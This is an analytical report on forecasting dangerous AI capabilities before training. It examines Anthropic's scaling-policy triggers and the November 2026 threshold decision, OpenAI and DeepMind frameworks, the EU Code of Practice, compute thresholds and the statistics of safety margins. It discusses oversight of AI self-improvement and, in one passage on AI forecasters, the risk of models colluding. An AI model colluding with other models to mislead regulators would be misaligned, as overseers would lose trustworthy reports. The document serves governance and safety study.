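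The rule therefore used both methods. It compared the new model with a single past model, the last one fully tested, and used a fitted trend to estimate the distance between them. An error in the trend changes the estimated distance. If the true slope were 20 points per tenfold increase, the same 15.5 points would count as a factor of six. If it were 32 points, they would count as a factor of three, and the model would not need full testing.

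Effective Compute could also miss an ability that appears abruptly. Anthropic planned to calculate it on a weighted mix of datasets from areas such as coding and science, and a jump in one dangerous skill might barely change the combined result. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

The six-month limit was even cruder, because six months of minor adjustments counted the same as six months in which a developer taught its models to reason at length. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of better fine-tuning, prompting and tools.

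Both triggers could apply during training or before release, since Anthropic planned to track Effective Compute throughout pre-training, but neither applied before training began. A developer planning a run with four times the compute and the same recipe could guess that the model would need full testing, but the policy did not require the developer to act on that guess.

### Pausing when a new model catches up

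Version 2.2 also included a rule for pausing training. The rule concerned the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections meant to stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing a model's weights. If a model needed this standard and Anthropic had not yet met it, the company promised not to train other models with "comparable or greater capabilities", defined as at least as much Effective Compute as the first model. Staff would monitor each new model during pre-training and pause the run if it reached that level.

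Suppose Anthropic could not yet secure model A and was training model B with the same recipe and five times the compute. B would reach A's level somewhat after the first fifth of its training, and the pause would begin then. This rule doesn't rely on a forecast that could be wrong. But by the time it applies, the company has a second model that it can't adequately protect.

One promise in version 2.2 did require a forecast. Anthropic said it would specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. To do this before training, the company would have to predict whether the model would reach the threshold, but the policy gave no procedure for making that prediction.

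### From a sixfold buffer to informal forecasts

The closest thing to such a procedure was a requirement to forecast how test results might change before the next round of full testing. Staff had to estimate how much elicitation (drawing out a model's abilities) would improve, and how the model would perform on the same tasks next time. Anthropic called these estimates informal and hoped to improve them enough to rely on them when judging risk. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

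For some abilities, Anthropic also used easier tasks as an early sign. If a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, the company considered that enough to conclude that the model had not reached the policy's thresholds for automated AI research. This relies on the plausible assumption that a model will learn the easier tasks first.

The first version of the policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level, a figure that version 2.0 dropped. In the October 2024 entry of its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. The company could not predict buffers confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

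Anthropic judged the risk from this lapse minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. By August 2026 it was less sure that improvement was smooth. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models.

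The sixfold buffer is the commitment in these policies that most clearly needed a numerical forecast of a dangerous capability. It lasted 13 months, and the company that made it concluded it could not produce the forecast.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026, dropping the 4-times rule, the six-month limit and the unilateral pause. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the 4-times rule appears only in the list of past changes. Version 3.4 was still the latest version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

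Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. These rules still compare a new model with past ones, but they set no numerical threshold and apply only to models the company is already using or releasing.

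Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development depend on its competitors' models and safeguards. If it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

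Both promises require forecasts about other companies' models as well as Anthropic's own. Other companies' models are harder to forecast because closed developers rarely publish the inputs a forecast needs. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: governments had not acted as it had hoped, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available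 by the time such studies finish.

This ambiguity is a serious problem for forecasting, because nobody can score a forecast that a model will cross a threshold if experts can't agree whether the finished model has crossed it. Forecasts of loss are easier to score, because a forecaster can check the predicted loss against the actual loss, as Marin did. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said that this was getting harder to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support a related claim, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from that model automating research.

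Anthropic's central argument for the rewrite was that if it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, find this convincing but see drawbacks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company considered the danger serious, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They still think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it would not follow.

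How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old promise was. A footnote in the earlier policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that people could easily take the commitment as binding, although Anthropic had always been able to revise it. Since version 3.1, the policy has also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

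Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The same incentive would favour low forecasts, and a developer has plenty of room to lower a forecast by choosing which past models to compare or which curve to fit. The new policy weakens this incentive by giving a high forecast milder consequences, but the forecast then also restrains the company less.

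### A threshold for the speed of progress

The new policy's threshold for automated AI research works differently from the others. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons that probably involve AI doing the research. The second route applies when:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate; and
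- automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. This is a fitted trend, and the question is whether its slope has doubled.

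Anthropic illustrates the doubling with Effective Compute in all but name. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, which makes a ninefold "effective scaleup". Progress at twice that rate would fit two years' growth into one:

9 × 9 = 81 times a year.

The company has revised this definition repeatedly. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year. This could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if AI is speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing, because other factors may keep cancelling out the gain. Anthropic said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

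The word "expects" allows a forecast to trigger the threshold before any model shows the acceleration. No other capability threshold in version 3.4 mentions expectations in this way.

### Anthropic's forecast in November 2026

Anthropic used that option on 10 November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company disclosed, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

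The same series of filings shows why waiting for measurements is risky. In the first version, in October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had happened before. Much of its evidence comes late, because benchmark results reflect research finished months earlier.

METR tried to measure the acceleration using Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from models that existed on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of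 the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

METR estimated the October acceleration at about a factor of two, with a range from 1.3 to 3. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues quote METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would satisfy the second condition (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

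With Anthropic's illustrative baseline of a factor of nine a year, the range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to anything from about 17 times a year (9^1.3) to 729 times (9^3). The threshold of 81 times is well inside that range, so the measurement alone isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic has crossed it. Also, if the baseline period already includes some acceleration due to AI, the new rate will look less exceptional than it is.

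Unlike with Marin's forecast, outsiders can't check the forecast behind Anthropic's decision or score it later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts of metrics for future models, and that the filing doesn't name those models or give the expected size or date of the acceleration. Anthropic said it redacted the material to avoid helping other developers move faster, which may be a good reason.

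Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training. The company plans to keep and analyse records of all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, improve its own search for ways around its safeguards, and publish the results. An outside expert must also review any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. It is unclear whether the November decision triggers this requirement, because the policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold, but the decision concerned a rate of progress and Anthropic named no model.

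*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further at the end of the month, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing development would be neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants the industry to slow down. He proposes a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. To enforce such limits, regulators would have to measure the rate of progress, and they would face the same difficulties with baselines and wide ranges.

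### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main rivals began with similar rules. The table shows how much progress would trigger new tests under each company's first policy. The last column shows how long it would take to reach the compute trigger if Effective Compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration.

| First policy | Increase in Effective Compute | Time limit | Months to reach the increase |
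|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 7.6 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | None | 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months | 9.8 |

At twice that rate of progress, each period in the last column would halve. The time limits would therefore usually have applied first at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three triggers used a fitted trend to measure progress from an earlier model or checkpoint, and could apply during training.

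OpenAI and Google DeepMind also dropped their multiples. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold its existing safeguards do not address. The framework doesn't specify whether to judge that chance from comparable past models or from a fitted trend. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for capabilities it rates High, and during development for those it rates Critical.

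One of OpenAI's Critical thresholds resembles Anthropic's rule about the speed of progress. OpenAI would consider AI capable of improving itself if a generation's worth of improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasted for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that does research better than human scientists. The fivefold speed-up is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling, and a company could train several models during the months it spends confirming that the pace has lasted.

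Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 relies on early-warning tests. Each has an alert level, set low enough to flag a model that could reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. Choosing the alert level requires a forecast of how much models will improve between rounds, as Anthropic's old buffer did, but the framework gives no formula for it. The company also said it would assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training "where appropriate".

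### Reference models in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes the most explicit use of comparable past models. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter covers large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

A signatory may compare a new model with a safe reference model, separately for each of these risks. The reference must have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also know enough about how the reference works, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

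- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in architecture, capabilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

A developer may ignore small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If it meets the conditions, it does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk.

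This compares the new model with a single comparable model, but it is not a forecast. A developer can check some of the conditions against its plan, such as whether the architecture differs, but it can measure benchmark scores only once the model exists. If it wrongly expected the new model to qualify, it would lose time and money and still have to arrange the outside evaluation.

The rule is more useful for smaller or cheaper versions of existing models than for frontier models, which developers train because they expect higher scores. Its main weakness is that lightweight benchmarks may miss an ability that appears only with better prompting or tools. The condition about known differences helps only if the developer looks for such differences.

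The Code also requires a forecast that doesn't depend on having a new model. Signatories divide risks into tiers and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and joint forecasts. Signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The Code doesn't prescribe a method, though a trend over release date is the obvious one.

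This is the clearest duty in these rules to forecast dangerous capabilities, and it applies before a developer trains the model. It sets no standard of accuracy, so Pimpale and colleagues' interval of almost eight years for matching experts on RE-Bench would be an acceptable type of answer. The Code also doesn't make the start of a training run depend on the estimate.

Signatories must also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, based for example on time, training compute or stages of development. A company could use a 4-times rule to set these points, but it isn't required to.

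The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but it helps companies meet mandatory duties in the AI Act that have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has had the power to fine the developers of these models since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

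### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

Companies can't reliably keep the second promise without some kind of forecast, because a company that discovers only after training that the risk is too high has already developed the model. But the signatories did not agree on a forecasting method, a required level of confidence or an outside check, and the words "as appropriate" let each company decide when an early assessment is needed. Anthropic said that version 2.2 of its policy helped to satisfy these commitments, even though that policy's forecasts before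 training were only informal.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly relied on training compute rather than capability forecasts. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider then has extra safety duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The 30-billion-parameter model planned in the first section would fall below both thresholds, while xAI's Grok 4 is above both by Epoch AI's estimate.

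These limits can take effect before training because a developer can calculate a run's compute from its training plan. Under the AI Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit or learning that it will. SB 53 covers developers that have begun training and intend to exceed the limit. Most of the resulting safety duties come later, but regulators can identify the relevant runs early.

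A compute limit is the crudest kind of trend because it is based only on capability rising with compute. It leaves out every other factor, such as the training data that set Phi-2 apart from Pythia 12B. A fixed limit also becomes less strict as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, then after two years a run just below 10^25 FLOP would match what had previously required almost 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

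The AI Act partly corrects for this. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can designate a model below the limit if other evidence shows similar capabilities, and it can change the limit as technology develops. But evidence of a model's capabilities will usually come from tests, so before a model can be tested, the rule depends almost entirely on compute.

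## What forecast error means for a commitment made before training

A developer that has promised stronger safeguards above a capability threshold must decide before training whether its forecast is low enough to go ahead without them, given how wrong the forecast could be.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer forecasts that its next model will score 40 on a test of a dangerous capability, and it has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 55 or more. If its forecast errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, the chance of crossing the threshold is:

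P(score ≥ 55) = 1 − Φ((55 − 40) / σ)

σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations. The chance is about 3% with a σ of 8 points and about 16% with a σ of 15 points.

Errors of both sizes are realistic for benchmark scores. If forecast errors are normally distributed, σ is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, so the 6-point error in Epoch AI's BIG-Bench study corresponds to a σ of about 8. The 16-point average error that Zhang and colleagues found for models with no known scores corresponds to a σ of about 20. For a dangerous capability, a developer would have to use a figure from ordinary benchmarks or estimate one from its own earlier forecasts.

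A short record makes σ uncertain. If the developer estimated the 8 points from only five past forecasts, the chance of crossing is about 6% rather than 3%, because the true σ could easily be larger.

### Setting the margin

The developer can also start from the chance it is willing to accept and work back to the margin it needs:

margin = z × σ

The value of z is 1.64 for a 5% chance and 2.33 for a 1% chance. The table shows the highest forecast at which the developer could train without stronger safeguards.

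| Acceptable chance of crossing 55 | Highest forecast if σ is 8 | Highest forecast if σ is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.7 | 35.8 |
| 5% | 41.8 | 30.3 |
| 1% | 36.4 | 20.1 |
| 0.1% | 30.3 | 8.6 |

With a σ of 15 and an acceptable chance of 5%, a forecast of 40 is about ten points too high. The developer could build the safeguards first or train a smaller model. The trend in the three-model example rises about 26 points per tenfold increase in compute, so lowering the forecast by ten points means cutting compute by almost 60%. The developer would therefore have reason to pay for more accurate forecasts, since reducing σ from 15 to 8 would let it use about 2.8 times as much compute at the same 5% chance.

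The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to include a safety margin when judging whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible limitations, and the Code's examples include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" and later capability improvements. The Code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies have published little about how they set these margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework 25% for its explanation of how its assessments account for later post-training improvements, and called for more detail on the forecasting behind its "safety buffer".

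### Why jumps make the normal curve too optimistic

A record of smooth improvement can give a σ of 8 that says nothing about jumps. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the errors behave as before, and a 10% chance that the ability appears abruptly and the score lands around 70, again with a σ of 8. The chance of crossing is then:

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 97% ≈ 12%

That is four times the figure from the normal curve alone. A wider margin barely helps, because even with a forecast of 20, the chance of crossing would still be almost 10%. A margin in points protects against ordinary errors, but to reduce the risk from a jump, the developer needs evidence about whether one is likely, or safeguards ready in case it happens.

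A good track record is weak evidence that the next run won't include a jump. If there were no jumps in 20 past forecasts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of one in the next run would still be 14%.

Forecasts can also be far off when the model already exists. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested a way for OpenAI to predict how often a finished model will misbehave after release. The team gave the new model the openings of real conversations with an earlier model and counted the bad responses. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. But for GPT-5.4, one of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. The team traced most of that error to differences between the simulation and real use. Checking past accuracy on other kinds of misbehaviour would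 not have revealed those differences.

### How much room the 4-times rule leaves

A fourfold increase in compute raises the score by about 15.5 points on the invented trend. The former 4-times rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) would therefore have let a developer go from a model that scored 40 to one that scored 55 without another full test.

The company's original sixfold buffer corresponds to about 20 points on this trend. A model at the edge of that buffer would be expected to score 4.5 points below the danger level after a fourfold increase. But a dangerous skill can improve faster than the rule's combined measure of progress. If the resulting forecast error has a standard deviation of 8 points, the chance of crossing the danger level before the next full test is about 28%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a buffer of about 13 times. These figures depend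 on the invented slope, but on any trend the buffer has to cover both the planned increase and the forecast error.

### Comparing the costs of the two errors

A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to train a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. One that is too high can delay a safe model. If H is the expected harm from the first error, D is the cost of the second and p is the chance of crossing, going ahead is the better choice only when:

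p × H < (1 − p) × D

At a 3% chance, H would have to be less than about 32 times D, and at 16%, less than about five times D. H is an average over possible outcomes, including those in which a model above the threshold is never stolen or misused, and nobody can estimate it well for a catastrophe. Even so, if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, H could easily exceed 32 times the harm from a few months' delay.

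The developer bears most of the losses from delay, while other people would suffer most of the harm. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, gives this as a reason for outside regulation. A developer that considers only its own losses will choose too small a margin.

A false alarm may also be less wasteful than it seems, because safeguards built too early for this model will probably be useful for the next one. If compute grows fivefold a year, the invented trend rises about 18 points a year, which closes a 15-point gap in about ten months.

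At the frontier, forecasts from unadjusted comparable models tend to be too low, which is the more dangerous error. If they are ten points too low on average, the expected result for a forecast of 40 is 50, and the chance of crossing 55 with a σ of 8 is 27%. A developer can estimate this bias by predicting its past models from still older ones, then add it to the new forecast. Fitted trends can miss in either direction when the recipe changes. The developer doesn't know in advance which way to correct them, so it needs a larger σ.

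Williams and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used GPT-5.4's predecessor as a comparable. Their simulation was more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before for only 11 of the 20 kinds. Of the 20 kinds, 11 changed in rate by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the simulation was more accurate for eight of those. The previous model was a good guide mainly where rates had changed little, which limits its use for a safety commitment, because such commitments matter most when there are large changes.

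### Using both methods and taking the more worrying forecast

A developer could make a forecast with each method and act on the higher one. Suppose a planned model would score 55, and each method's errors have a standard deviation of 8. A single forecast would be 40 or below about 3% of the time. If the two methods' errors were independent, both forecasts would be that low about once in 1,100 runs. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, both would be that low about once in 55 runs.

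The higher correlation is more realistic when both methods use the same past models. If none of those models has made the jump above chance, both methods will forecast near-chance performance. If the new model will get a kind of post-training that none of them had, neither forecast will include its effect. Adjusting a comparable model's result for extra compute also requires a slope from a fitted trend. The two forecasts will therefore agree closely, and a developer could mistake that agreement for confirmation.

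Forecasts from comparable past models and from fitted trends are more likely to share errors when they rely on public evidence. Of the 71 quantitative results that Costa examined, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa points out that these are not independent replications, because they share tasks and methods. A flaw in those tasks could distort both kinds of forecast in the same way.

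Taking the higher forecast also biases the estimate upward, by about 4.5 points on average if the errors are independent with a σ of 8. This bias acts as a small safety margin, but it comes entirely from disagreement between the methods, so it shrinks as they share more data. It is better to set the margin separately and choose comparables from outside the data used to fit the trend. Llama 30B would have been such a comparable for Falcon 40B.

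### Choosing a convenient reference or curve

A developer that wants a low forecast can usually get one without falsifying anything. It can leave out the strongest comparable model, start the trend at a different date, choose another test or assume a lower ceiling for the curve. If five reasonable methods have independent errors with a standard deviation of 8 points, the lowest of their forecasts will be about nine points too low on average, even though each method is unbiased. A developer may also bias its forecast unintentionally if its staff keep checking high forecasts for mistakes but accept low ones.

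Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by contrast, a developer benefits from choosing the most capable safe reference model it can justify, because the new model must score no higher than the reference. The Code limits this by requiring the developer to justify its choice to the EU's AI Office and leave a wide enough margin for uncertainty. The developer must also know how the reference model works, which in practice favours its own models.

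Companies also judge many of their own results. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic, even after its 2026 rewrite, largely sets its own safety goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact.

### Publishing the forecast beforehand

Before training, a developer could publish its forecast, the comparables it considered, the formula, the error range and the score at which it will strengthen its safeguards. This would prevent it from switching methods after seeing the result or quietly dropping a forecast that failed. The developer could still choose a convenient method at the start, but a series of forecasts would expose a consistent bias. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, five in a row would be too low only about 3% of the time.

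Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies disclose a planned model's expected capability and whether it will approach a risk threshold, along with the planned compute, the dates of the run and a description of the data. Outsiders could then check whether the forecast is consistent with the compute and data, since scaling laws link both to expected performance. A company that announced a huge run but forecast modest capability would face questions. This check would miss the effect of unusually good data, as with Phi-2.

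Companies may object that the figures reveal their costs and release dates to competitors. Belfield suggests giving sensitive details only to governments or other trusted bodies, and argues that the extra work would be small because companies already have this information.

The record should also include runs in which the ability never appeared. Howe argues that researchers need such cases to judge an early-warning method, because they can't measure its false alarms without them. A developer that predicted danger before every run would never miss a dangerous model, but its forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell dangerous models from safe ones.

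Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and scoring rules and fixed their predictions before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after GPT-5.4's release. They also reported that their hypothesis about beating the previous model's rates had failed. A developer could do the same for capability forecasts, but fix the predictions earlier, before training.

### Testing during training instead

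The main alternative to relying on a forecast is to test the model at intervals and act on what it can already do. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Forecasts would help companies plan their safeguards, but a test result would trigger the obligation. The trigger could include a buffer, so that a company acts when a model comes close to the dangerous capability.

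Measuring the model itself also avoids much of the uncertainty in a forecast from other models, as the early readings from Marin's Hero Run showed for loss. Many companies already plan such measurements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that these policies typically schedule tests during training as well as before and after deployment.

A partly trained model has not had its post-training, so it can seem much less capable than the finished model will be. Evaluators can narrow this gap by fine-tuning a copy at each checkpoint, and Anthropic required at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools in its full tests. But a brief fine-tune may not reproduce the effects of months of reinforcement learning. Failing a test also doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*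 (2024) argues that current evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities or reliably forecast those of future models.

Scheduling tests during training also requires a forecast. If a developer tests each time compute doubles, the last interval covers half of the run, and the score on the invented trend rises by almost eight points during it. The developer has to decide whether that gap between tests is safe. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists planned increases in model size among the factors that affect when to test. Timing from an earlier run helps only partly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that capabilities generally emerge at similar stages in repeated runs, but some runs differ substantially.

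Security is the hardest problem for this approach, because by the time a test finds a dangerous capability halfway through training, the weights are already worth stealing. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic allowed for temporary measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and promised to delete them if nothing else was adequate. Deletion removes the risk only if nobody has copied the weights, and the developer loses its whole investment in the run.

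Different safeguards therefore need different triggers. A company can add filters on a model's answers after testing the finished model, provided it withholds release until the filters work. It has to decide on protection against theft much earlier, when it may have only a forecast.

### Proposals for and against relying on forecasts

Some proposals would make developers justify a training run before it starts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, when planning a new run. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that technical teams present such a case to the project's board before pre-training and again before post-training. A case made before pre-training can't include tests of the new model, so it would have to rely on a forecast, safeguards strong enough for a worse outcome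 than forecast, or both.

Abaluck goes further and would base legal requirements on forecasts. Several AI models would read each developer's code, training runs and research notes, then estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1 to 12 months. Developers would need authorisation for training runs above a set level of forecast risk. Abaluck argues that rules based on demonstrated capabilities may take effect only after a dangerous change has happened.

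Disasters are too rare to show whether such forecasts are accurate, so Abaluck would first test the forecasters on more frequent events, such as the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Abaluck finds that the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the median member of the public, but still less accurate than the best humans. Using models from different developers would make collusion harder, but the models would all read the same records and could make the same mistake. Abaluck leaves open how high a probability should stop a training run.

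Critics of capability triggers would rather limit compute directly. In the discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3*, one commenter argues that a company hasn't committed to a pause if it can change the commitment at any time, and favours regulation that limits training compute. Another participant replies that there has been almost no political support for such limits. Regulators could enforce a compute limit without forecasting each model's capabilities, but they would still have to estimate what models trained with that much compute could do when choosing the limit.
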